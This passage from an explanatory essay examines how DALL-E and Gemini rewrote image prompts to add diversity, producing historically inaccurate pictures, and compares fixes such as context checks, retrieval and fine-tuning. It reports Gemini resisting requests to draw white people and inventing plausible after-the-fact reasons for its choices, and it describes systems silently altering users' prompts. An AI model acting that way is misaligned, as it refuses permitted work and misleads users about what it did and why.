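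In another comparison, from March and April 2024, Brookings researchers asked DALL-E 3 for "a group of rich people". The rewritten prompt began with "A diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity, and the pictures mostly lacked it.

Rich people are equally varied whether or not the prompt contains the words "a group of". The rewriting therefore seems to have depended on the wording rather than on whether variety suited the subject, as one would expect if the system did not check for this. Neither prompt was about the past, though, so this evidence is indirect.

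Nover's own test suggests that the system could tell historical periods apart. DALL-E refused to draw an American soldier in the Second World War or any later conflict, but it would draw one in the First World War or any earlier conflict. Using the period to decide whose race to vary would have required much the same ability.

### Gemini

Google admitted that it had overlooked cases that shouldn't show a range of people, which suggests that a check was missing. *Google's mistake with Gemini* (mathbabe, 2024) similarly argues that Google "stuck diversity into everything, at scale", whether or not it made historical sense.

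Nobody outside Google could compare Gemini's pictures with and without the intervention, so Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) imitated it in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*. They gave GPT-3.5 the leaked DALL-E 3 instruction to state each person's descent and gender, and sent the rewritten prompts to FLUX.1 Schnell. For various historical prompts, the results resembled the pictures that people had reported from Gemini. The comparison was informal and can't show how Gemini worked, but one instruction to a language model was enough to produce such errors.

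Gemini's refusals spoiled what should have been an easy test, which was to state the identity outright in the prompt. The Atlantic's *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis* reports that Gemini seemed to resist drawing white people at all when users pressed it. A refusal doesn't show whether the image model could have drawn the picture.

When another user asked for the "King of England", Gemini produced a middle-aged white man, an illustration of Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*. The model could evidently draw white men and had learned who the king was, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the other two people.

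Gemini's text answers might even point to a deliberate override. Noahpinion's *This is not a good way to fight racism in America* reproduces an answer in which Gemini explained its non-white British monarchs as a way to "recognize the increasing diversity in present-day Britain". Chatbots readily make up plausible reasons for what they have just done, so the answer is not conclusive evidence that the variety was intentional, as Noahpinion considers it to be. It does suggest that the language model had learned that Britain used to be less diverse.

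Fixing the intervention would not have made Gemini's historical images reliable. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reported Google's warning that the tool could still produce inaccurate results because such systems hallucinate, or make things up.

### What a viewer can reasonably conclude

A user who types "a pope" and gets a picture of a woman sees only their own prompt and the picture. A client who got that picture from a human illustrator would assume that the illustrator knew little about popes or was making a point. Few clients would suspect that someone had secretly changed the order before the illustrator saw it. When the system hides the changed prompt, users are just as reasonable in blaming the model, though they are often wrong.

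The mistake could make people trust the system too little. Someone who thinks the model never learned that popes are men should also doubt its pictures of Roman streets and Viking ships, even though a word for race or gender might not have affected them. Learning about the hidden words would remove that doubt, but it would also make the person wonder what else the company changes without telling anyone. One participant in the study by Shaw and colleagues felt that the imitation of Gemini was "trying to change our perception of the event itself".

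People who don't know the history may instead trust the picture too much, because they have no reason to suspect either the model or the company. None of the studies discussed here measured trust before and after people learned about hidden words, so the size of these effects is unknown.

### Which people an open prompt should return

Calling a picture wrong presupposes some standard for what the system should have drawn. The table compares four possible standards.

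| Standard | "A street scene in Tokyo" | "A medieval English knight" |
|---|---|---|
| The historical record | Depends on the year, which the prompt leaves open | White men, with very rare exceptions |
| Present local shares | Mostly Japanese people | About four in five white, half of them women |
| World shares | Very few Japanese people | Mostly non-white, half of them women |
| The full range of readings | Various streets, people and perhaps periods | Various knights, perhaps including fictional ones |

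Brookings used the Tokyo example, along with one about Reykjavik, to argue that realistic pictures should show the mix of people typical of each city. This standard works well for present-day places but badly for the knight, because England's population has changed a great deal since the time of knights. OpenAI chose to have DALL-E 2 reflect the makeup of the world's population, which fits neither the cities nor the knight.

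The fourth standard, a varied set of pictures, comes from Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), who call it "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out" in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. For "a boss", the set would show many different people. They call the vague picture, such as a stick figure, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out".

A perfectly ambiguous picture would fit exactly the same scenes as the text. The diverse approach produces several pictures, each fitting only scenes that the text allows, which together cover as many of those scenes as possible. Hutchinson and colleagues think this approach is usually more practical, because many ambiguities in language have no visual equivalent. For example, no single picture can show a "bat" that might be either an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

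A set of images can cover the range of readings without showing each one in proportion to how common it is. That suits a set of four pictures, which is too small to reflect a country's population. However, Hutchinson and colleagues leave open which possibilities belong in the range, and people disagree about this in the case of the knight. A South Asian woman in a knight's armour falls inside W(T) if the text describes an imagined world but not if it describes the real Middle Ages, and the word "medieval" doesn't settle which one the user has in mind.

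### The case for accuracy

People who can't check a picture have the most to gain from accuracy. A pupil who asks for a picture of a Victorian parliament, for example, may have no other idea what one looked like. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that viewers may believe a fake photorealistic picture more readily than a fake text. They also point out that an ambiguous prompt can have one reading that matches reality and others that don't, so an innocent request can produce misinformation.

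The best objection is that removing the diversity wording restores the model's defaults, which may be no more historically accurate. About 2.5 million Indians served in the Second World War, so a generator that always drew white men for "a soldier of the British Empire in 1943" would also be inaccurate. The models in HistVis similarly drew mostly white people in scenes from earlier centuries.

Viewers are also less likely to notice an error that matches what they expect. One of Shaw and colleagues' participants, who was making a set of pictures of Arab people, rejected a picture of a Sudanese Arab because it "just does not resonate with me". The participant did so even while acknowledging that the set lacked Sudanese Arabs. If people judge accuracy by familiarity, they will complain about a picture of a Black Viking but overlook the error in a picture that leaves out Indian soldiers.

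This objection counts strongly against leaving prompts unchanged but only weakly against aiming for accuracy. Accurate pictures of the British Empire's soldiers would include many Indians, and accurate pictures of German soldiers would still show mostly white men.

### The case for deliberate variety

Jacobi and Sag (2024) write in *We are the AI Problem* that when developers do nothing, white, able-bodied Western men dominate the pictures of high-status people, while women, people of colour and disabled people are mostly absent, except in low-status roles. If such pictures shape people's ideas of who can lead or succeed, developers have a good reason to vary them.

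Noahpinion extends the argument to history, using the term "retroactive representation" for depicting a country's past with today's mix of people. Such depictions can help citizens whose ancestors weren't among the founders feel that the national story is theirs. Offert and Phan dislike OpenAI's method but concede that it is arguably an effective way to disrupt the habit of treating white people as the default.

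But variety can also hide who excluded whom. Jacobi and Sag's worst example is a picture that shows members of a minority as their own historical oppressors, such as a Black soldier in the German army of 1943. Such a picture makes a racist regime look inclusive without giving anyone a better place in history, which works against the purpose of the intervention. One participant in Shaw and colleagues' study said that similar pictures of the Second World War could lead to misconceptions "down the line of colorblind racism".

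According to an opinion article in Newsweek, the complaints about Gemini involved no "lasting or physical harm", unlike those about facial recognition that works poorly on dark-skinned people. That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't show that the pictures were harmless, because misleading people about the past is bad even if it injures no one.

Jacobi and Sag attribute the errors to biased historical data, present-day inequality, the conflict between accuracy and hopes for diversity, and AI systems' tendency towards averages. They conclude that the problem is social rather than technological, because the models reflect the society that produced their data.

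They are right about the default depictions, but their explanation fits the ahistorical pictures less well. People don't seriously disagree about whether the German army of 1943 should look diverse, and Google didn't want those pictures either. A competent check for historical prompts would have prevented them without resolving the underlying conflicts.

### The comparison with casting

Some people would treat generated pictures as works of imagination, like plays with colour-blind casting, in which directors choose actors without regard to race. Shaw and colleagues mention the musical *Hamilton*, in which people of colour play the American Founding Fathers. Its success suggests that audiences don't always mind when a depiction contradicts the historical record. Hutchinson and colleagues note that people may not expect truthfulness from an application made for entertainment.

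The comparison with *Hamilton* works well for a user who wants an illustration for a fantasy novel, but badly for Gemini. Noahpinion argues that the musical "invites you to suspend disbelief", while Gemini "orders you to accept a lie". The theatre audience knows that Alexander Hamilton wasn't Puerto Rican and understands what the casting is meant to express. Gemini gave no sign that its images departed from history.

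*Hamilton*'s casting also wasn't really colour-blind, because its producers chose actors of colour on purpose. A white actor played King George III in the original production, so the contrast was part of the meaning. DALL-E 2's random draw had no such meaning and resembled literally colour-blind casting, except that the audience didn't know it was happening.

A label such as "imagined scene" would partly answer this objection, but people often copy pictures without their captions. It is harder to separate a stage production from its context. The argument from imagination is therefore much stronger for an obvious painting or cartoon than for a picture that someone could mistake for a historical photograph.

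### How viewers react

Shaw and colleagues tested reactions directly. They asked 29 students at an American university to choose a subject, such as a historical event, and make a collage of ten pictures about it. Each student used four programs, all with the same image model:

- The plain program drew the user's prompt unchanged.
- The "diverse" program was the imitation of Gemini.
- A third program suggested more detailed prompts for the user to choose from.
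- The "agonistic" program, named after the Greek word for struggle, looked up controversies about the subject on Wikipedia and offered competing interpretations, with reasons, before drawing.

Students felt less in control with the diverse program than with the plain one. They often rejected the diverse program's pictures as inaccurate, especially for historical subjects. One student, who had chosen China's Communist revolution, complained that the program seemed to have put present-day people "into the wrong time period". Others found the variety inauthentic. This is a different complaint, because even an accurate picture can seem to include people only for the sake of variety.

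The program also failed at its own goal, since adding varied people evidently didn't make the students value variety. They mentioned diversity as a reason for about a quarter of the pictures they added from it, slightly less often than with the plain program. They did so for nearly half of the pictures they added from the agonistic program, so giving students a reason for variety evidently did often lead them to value it.

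But they didn't reject all added diversity. Their appropriateness ratings for the plain and diverse programs did not differ significantly, and one student welcomed a varied crowd worshipping Jesus because "that's just how it is".

The agonistic program could also produce variety without contradicting history. One student asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, expecting white men around a table, and the program offered Haiti's declaration as another reading. The student realised that the prompt hadn't named a country. Another student included non-white women in a collage on women's suffrage because the program offered an interpretation about the organisations that Black women led.

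These results come from a small group of students at one university. The plain program always came first, so some of the differences may reflect practice or boredom. The students also knew they were testing software, and may have been more critical than people who just want a picture.

Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, avoided part of that last problem by waiting until the end to tell their 17 participants that the pictures came from AI. Participants compared pictures from plain prompts with pictures from prompts that GPT-4o had rewritten to reduce stereotypes. The rewriting lowered the team's stereotype score by 51–69%, depending on the type of prompt.

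People wanted diversity but often found the stereotypical pictures closer to what they had expected. For "a Bangladeshi person", one participant expected dark skin and facial hair, but the rewritten prompts tended to produce city streets and offices. The same participant was disappointed to see no men among the pictures of "a beautiful person". Another at first thought light-skinned, Western-looking women matched that prompt, then preferred the varied set after seeing it.

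Fifteen of the 17 participants were Black or Asian, so white viewers aren't the only ones drawn to familiar pictures. However, none of the prompts concerned the past, and people may accept an unexpected image of a "beautiful person" more easily than an unexpected image of a pope.

Penn State described an experiment with 344 participants in which a tool that coached users on their prompts made them more aware of bias in AI systems but less satisfied with the experience. A company that wants its image generator to feel effortless therefore has a commercial reason to hide its corrections for bias, which leaves users unable to tell whether an error comes from a hidden instruction or from ignorance of history.

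## Ways to keep variety without falsifying the past

A developer who wants varied firefighters and accurate knights has four main options. The table applies each of them to "a medieval English knight".

| Design | What it needs | What happens to the knight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the context before adding words | A language model that reads the prompt | The system leaves him a white man | One wrong judgement can spoil all the pictures |
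| Supply facts | A language model, and ideally a search | The prompt gains a sentence about who knights were | It is slower, and some image models can't handle the longer prompt |
| Show the changed prompt, or let users turn changes off | A text field or a switch | He may still be wrong at first, but the user can see why | It only helps users who look and who know the history |
| Change the model | A target mix of people, computing time and tests | It depends on whether training treated knights differently from firefighters | There is no changed prompt to inspect |

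### Checking the context first

Friedrich and colleagues built a context check for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Before the image model generated an image, Meta's language model Llama 3 filled in the blanks for gender and descent in a sentence about the face of the person in the prompt. Llama's answers varied, so the researchers collected several for each prompt and took a majority vote. In one method, they then steered the image model only on the traits that Llama had left open. In the other, they added Llama's suggestions to the prompt.

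For the knight, Llama should fill the blanks with "male" and "Western", the nearest of the benchmark's four racial groups. The software would then either leave gender and race alone or add both words to the prompt. For "firefighter", Llama should leave both traits open, and the software could vary them.

Both methods added fewer people who didn't belong than random steering did. Prompt rewriting had the best precision and recall in the comparison, ahead of plain Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Adobe's Firefly. This is good evidence that a check can increase both variety and accuracy, though only for 60 short prompts. The benchmark lists "crusader knight" as a prompt that implies a gender but not a race, so it probably wouldn't count a South Asian crusader as an error.

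Llama's sentence also has a weakness, because asking what a person in a given role looks like invites the most typical answer. For "a cowboy on a cattle trail in 1870", that answer is probably a white man, and the software would then remove the Black cowboys who belong in some of the pictures. A better check would establish which groups took part and in roughly what shares, with separate answers for race and gender, since a medieval English peasant could be a woman.

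Even an imperfect check would help. In the earlier example with invented weights, DALL-E 2's rule had a 92% chance of producing at least one wrong knight in a set of four. If a check recognised nine in ten historical prompts and blocked the added words for those, the chance would fall to 0.1 × 92%, or about 9%. The remaining errors would be clustered, because when the check missed a prompt, the rule could add words for any of the four pictures.

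Some newer methods have the same gap as OpenAI's rule. *BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides prompts into neutral ones, which should produce men and women equally often, and explicit ones, whose stated gender the system should keep. It counts a prompt as neutral if it doesn't explicitly specify a gender, so the method would treat "a medieval English knight" as neutral and aim for as many women as men.

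For captions, BioPro uses a subtler check. It measures how strongly the model's internal representation of a picture leans towards one gender, and leaves the representation unchanged if it leans strongly. The same test might not separate knights from chief executives in prompts, because "a CEO" can also lean heavily towards men, and the representation doesn't show whether that comes from a stereotype or from history.

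The results in *FairImagen* are somewhat more encouraging. Its edits to the prompt's embedding increased the share of women in male-dominated modern jobs, but "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France" still produced mostly men. Only a rival method, which added words to the prompt, produced women blacksmiths. Perhaps the historical associations were strong enough to survive FairImagen's edit. But FairImagen also changed gender less in general, which may explain some of its historical accuracy. It scored 0.56 for gender fairness, against 0.73 for the rival method and 0.17 for the unchanged model. The historical test didn't cover race.

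### Can language models tell when groups differ?

A context check depends on a language model's judgement about when a difference between groups matters. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgement directly. Its examples of models lacking this judgement include Gemini's images of soldiers and Gemini's recommendation of Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

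They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets are about facts, such as which of two countries had a higher share of Christians in 2010. The other four are about values, such as whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

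The researchers calculated two scores for each set:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

In the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, A counts the correct answers, B counts those that pick the wrong group, and C counts those that treat the groups alike. In the 1,000 questions where the model should treat the groups alike, D and E count the answers that pick one group or the other. A model that gets 600 of the first set right and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the second scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. Guessing gives a third on both.

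GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness, even on questions of fact. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

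Under its leaked instructions for DALL-E 3, ChatGPT had to diversify people and keep its choices realistic in the same step, and the request for diversity may have distorted its judgement of what was realistic. For a prompt about historical knights, it would be safer to ask the model who the knights were before giving it any instruction about diversity. Better wording alone probably won't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues encouraged models to notice differences, difference awareness rose but contextual awareness fell.

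In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model first decide only whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, and then answer the question based on that decision. They tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on four sets of questions. The two-step method had the best difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

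The researchers conclude that models often have the ability but default to equal treatment, the easier answer, when they have to do everything at once. The improvement supports this, but it doesn't prove that the same is true for images of knights. The researchers used only the questions about values, since a model might get facts wrong only because it lacks the knowledge. They also found that correcting the model's first decision sometimes made its final answer worse. An image generator could likewise identify the Middle Ages correctly and still write a bad prompt.

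### Supplying the facts

For questions of fact, Wang and colleagues recommend retrieval, which means giving the model relevant documents to read before it answers. Wan and colleagues had already tried this with pictures, in a method they call Fact-Augmented Intervention. It has four steps:

1. The software starts with a prompt for people in a historical event, including the request for diversity.
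2. It asks a language model what the racial or gender mix of those people was. In one version the model relies on what it learned in training. In the other, the software searches Wikipedia and gives the model the most relevant extracts.
3. The language model turns its conclusion into an instruction for an image generator.
4. The software joins this instruction to the original prompt, and DALL-E 3 draws the picture.

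The final prompt for the knight might ask for one "irrespective of skin color" and also state that medieval English knights were white men. The two parts conflict, but the factual one is much more specific. The table gives involved accuracy, DoFaiR's measure of whether a picture shows the right groups and leaves out the others.

| Diversity wording | Plain prompt | With the wording | Plus "think step by step" | Plus recalled facts | Plus retrieved facts |
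|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: "irrespective" phrase | 64.9% | 56.4% | 62.9% | 60.9% | 69.5% |
| Race: "from diverse racial groups" | 64.9% | 56.6% | 64.8% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| Gender: "irrespective" phrase | 78.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 79.3% |
| Gender: "from diverse gender groups" | 78.4% | 71.7% | 70.0% | 80.2% | 77.5% |

Retrieved facts raised DALL-E 3's accuracy for race from 56.4% to 69.5% when the prompt included the "irrespective" phrase from Bansal and colleagues. That is higher than the 64.9% the model reached without any diversity wording, so the facts also corrected some mistakes that the wording did not cause.

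They did this mainly by removing people. The average number of wrong races per picture fell from 2.6 to 1.6, calculated as before by combining accuracy with excess diversity. But the number of races wrongly left out rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the same as with the plain prompt. For these events, the facts mostly cancelled the request for diversity and did little to direct it towards groups who had been there.

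"Think step by step" did less well on average because the model still had to follow the request for diversity, even when its reasoning correctly identified an event as all male. In Fact-Augmented Intervention, the model has to identify the historical mix and write an instruction that reproduces it. However, with the "irrespective" phrase for race, using recalled facts scored two points lower than step-by-step reasoning.

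Retrieval also had an unfair advantage in this test. Wan and colleagues made DoFaiR's answer key from Wikipedia and searched for the supplied facts with the same kind of queries, so the retrieved facts could come from much of the same material as the answers. This may explain part of retrieval's lead over recalled facts, but not why recalled facts brought gender accuracy back to about the level of the plain prompt. Even the 69.5% is slightly below the roughly 72% that a generator drawing only white people would have scored, so retrieval was far from making DALL-E 3 reliable.

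Retrieval is most useful for obscure events. Any good language model can describe a medieval English knight without it, but may have little information about the dock workers in a forgotten strike. Retrieval requires an extra search and a longer prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced such distorted faces from the longer prompts that Wan and colleagues tested the method only on DALL-E 3.

OpenAI left a second prompt rewriter out of DALL-E 3 partly to keep it fast, but companies now accept longer waits. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the product's thinking mode can search the web live to turn a simple prompt into a researched picture.

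Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) also reports a gain from thinking and search, with a score of 1,114 for factual infographics when both are turned on and 1,074 when they are off. The gain is small. On the usual scale for such scores, people would prefer the version with both about 56% of the time. Making an infographic is also a very different test from depicting a crowd of historical people.

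### Showing or switching off the changes

DALL-E 3's API returned the rewritten prompt in a field called "revised_prompt". In the OpenAI forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a developer posted an example in which the original prompt described a happy child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The revised prompt changed Kate to "a jubilant Caucasian girl who shall remain anonymous" and made her friends two boys and two girls, each with a different stated ethnicity.

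The field let the developer check every change. The system had specified everyone's ethnicity, removed Kate's name and set the number of friends at four, all without being asked. If an image had shown a historically inaccurate knight, the developer could have seen at once whether the rewriting was responsible.

But the developer had found the field by accident and wanted OpenAI to publicise the practice. Someone using an app built on the API would see the revised prompt only if the app displayed it. The developer also wanted to turn off the rewriting of ethnicity, but the API didn't allow this. Another user suggested stating everyone's ethnicity in the prompt.

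Showing users the revised prompt answers the objection to secrecy but doesn't make the first picture any more accurate. A user who knows about knights can add "a white man" and try again, but a pupil who doesn't may read "a South Asian woman in plate armour" in the revised prompt and take it as confirmation that the picture is accurate.

An off switch for the hidden words would help with the knight, since the default depictions are mostly white men. But it would also bring back the skewed defaults for firefighters and for scenes such as 18th-century farming outside Europe. The switch is useful for people who need their prompts used exactly as written, but it is a poor substitute for checking the context of each prompt.

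In 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that its automatic changes to prompts could alter their meaning and might not suit every user. It planned to help people customise how ChatGPT wrote prompts for DALL-E 3. Its current API guide, *Image generation*, explains that a chat model such as GPT-5.5 still revises prompts automatically, "for improved performance", and returns the revised text. Developers can also call OpenAI's image models directly, which should avoid this revision. The guide's description of the revision doesn't mention race or gender.

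A revised prompt shows only changes made to the wording. In March 2025, OpenAI introduced 4o image generation, in which the model behind ChatGPT generates the images itself. If training changes which people such a model depicts, the prompt can stay as the user wrote it and won't show the change.

### Changing the model

*Fair Diffusion* (2023) introduced a way to steer an image model as it generates each picture. For example, the method can push some pictures towards "female" and others towards "male" until the set has the chosen proportions. The model's weights stay the same, so the method falls between changing the prompt and retraining. The paper also suggests using such tools to depart deliberately from real-world proportions in order to "amplify fairness".

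Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, fine-tuned the model itself. Their method compares the mix of people in the generated pictures with a target chosen by the developer, then adjusts the model to reduce the difference. In one demonstration, they set a target of 75% young and 25% old people while also reducing gender and racial bias.

These methods can reach a target, but someone still has to choose it. *FairGen* (2025) can maintain any preset mix but does not define a fair one, because the definition may depend on the use. For "firefighter", equal numbers of men and women are a defensible target. For the knight, the target should be almost entirely white men. A developer who set one target for both would build into the model the same uniform rule that DALL-E 2 applied to prompts.

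A model fine-tuned to draw more women as executives and engineers may also draw more women as knights, unless its training includes knights as a counterexample. Friedrich and colleagues warn that both steering and fine-tuning tend to diversify people even where the context rules it out.

Training without historical tests hides such errors more than it avoids them. They would be harder to trace than DALL-E 2's, because no stray word could appear on a sign and no field would list the change. Outsiders would have to compare many pictures from before and after the training, but companies often withdraw the old model.

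Pictures of groups need finer control. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) found that steering the demographics of a whole scene at once makes the people in it more alike. Its method locates each person partway through generating the image and steers each one separately. On two image models, this produced much more varied groups with little loss of quality. The method could let a picture of a cattle drive show one Black cowboy among four, if a language model or a historian supplied that share.

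OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) provides the best evidence that a newer model can improve both variety and accuracy. OpenAI compared 4o image generation with DALL-E 3 on vague prompts for one person, such as "a doctor", and also tested prompts that should always give the same race or gender, such as "The founding fathers".

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
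| Women, vague prompts for one person | 14% | 21% |
| Non-white people, vague prompts for one person | 10% | 33% |
| Expected race or gender, prompts that determine it | 92% | 97% |

The newer model produced more varied images when the prompt left room for variety and more accurate ones when it didn't. OpenAI doesn't explain how much of the improvement came from training and how much from instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. But it does show that a company can improve variety and accuracy at the same time.

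Even at 97% accuracy, a user who made four pictures would still get at least one wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 28% for DALL-E 3, if errors were independent. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts. The Founding Fathers are among the easiest cases, because so many people complained about Gemini's version of them.

### What OpenAI and Google now say

In the same document, OpenAI says it wants the model to fill in missing details in ways that "reflect relevant context". The model should show a relevant range of people without always choosing the most common group. This is a much better policy for the knight than weighting by world population, because the medieval setting is part of the context.

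OpenAI also expects the model to follow an identity the user states, even if the result is historically inaccurate. Someone who asks for a Black woman as a medieval English knight should get that image. This seems right, since the user has chosen to depart from history and doesn't need a correction.

OpenAI's longer-term goal is to adapt images from vague prompts to the user's location. That could work well for "a doctor", but a knight's appearance shouldn't depend on whether the user lives in Lagos or Osaka. OpenAI doesn't say which should take priority if the user's location and the prompt's historical setting conflict.

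OpenAI has published less about this since then. Its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 report how often the safety systems stop pictures such as sexual, violent or hateful ones, but give no figures for race, gender or historical accuracy. The 97% score describes a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3.1 Flash Image as suitable for "historically accurate scenes", but lists factuality among the model's limitations. Its published results don't include a test of how the model depicts people. Google's clearest policy is still Raghavan's 2024 statement that people in a particular historical context should look as the prompt requires. In Balestri's 2026 audit, software classified about 96% of the people generated by an earlier Google model as white, which suggests that too little variety may now be the more common failure when prompts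 don't specify race.
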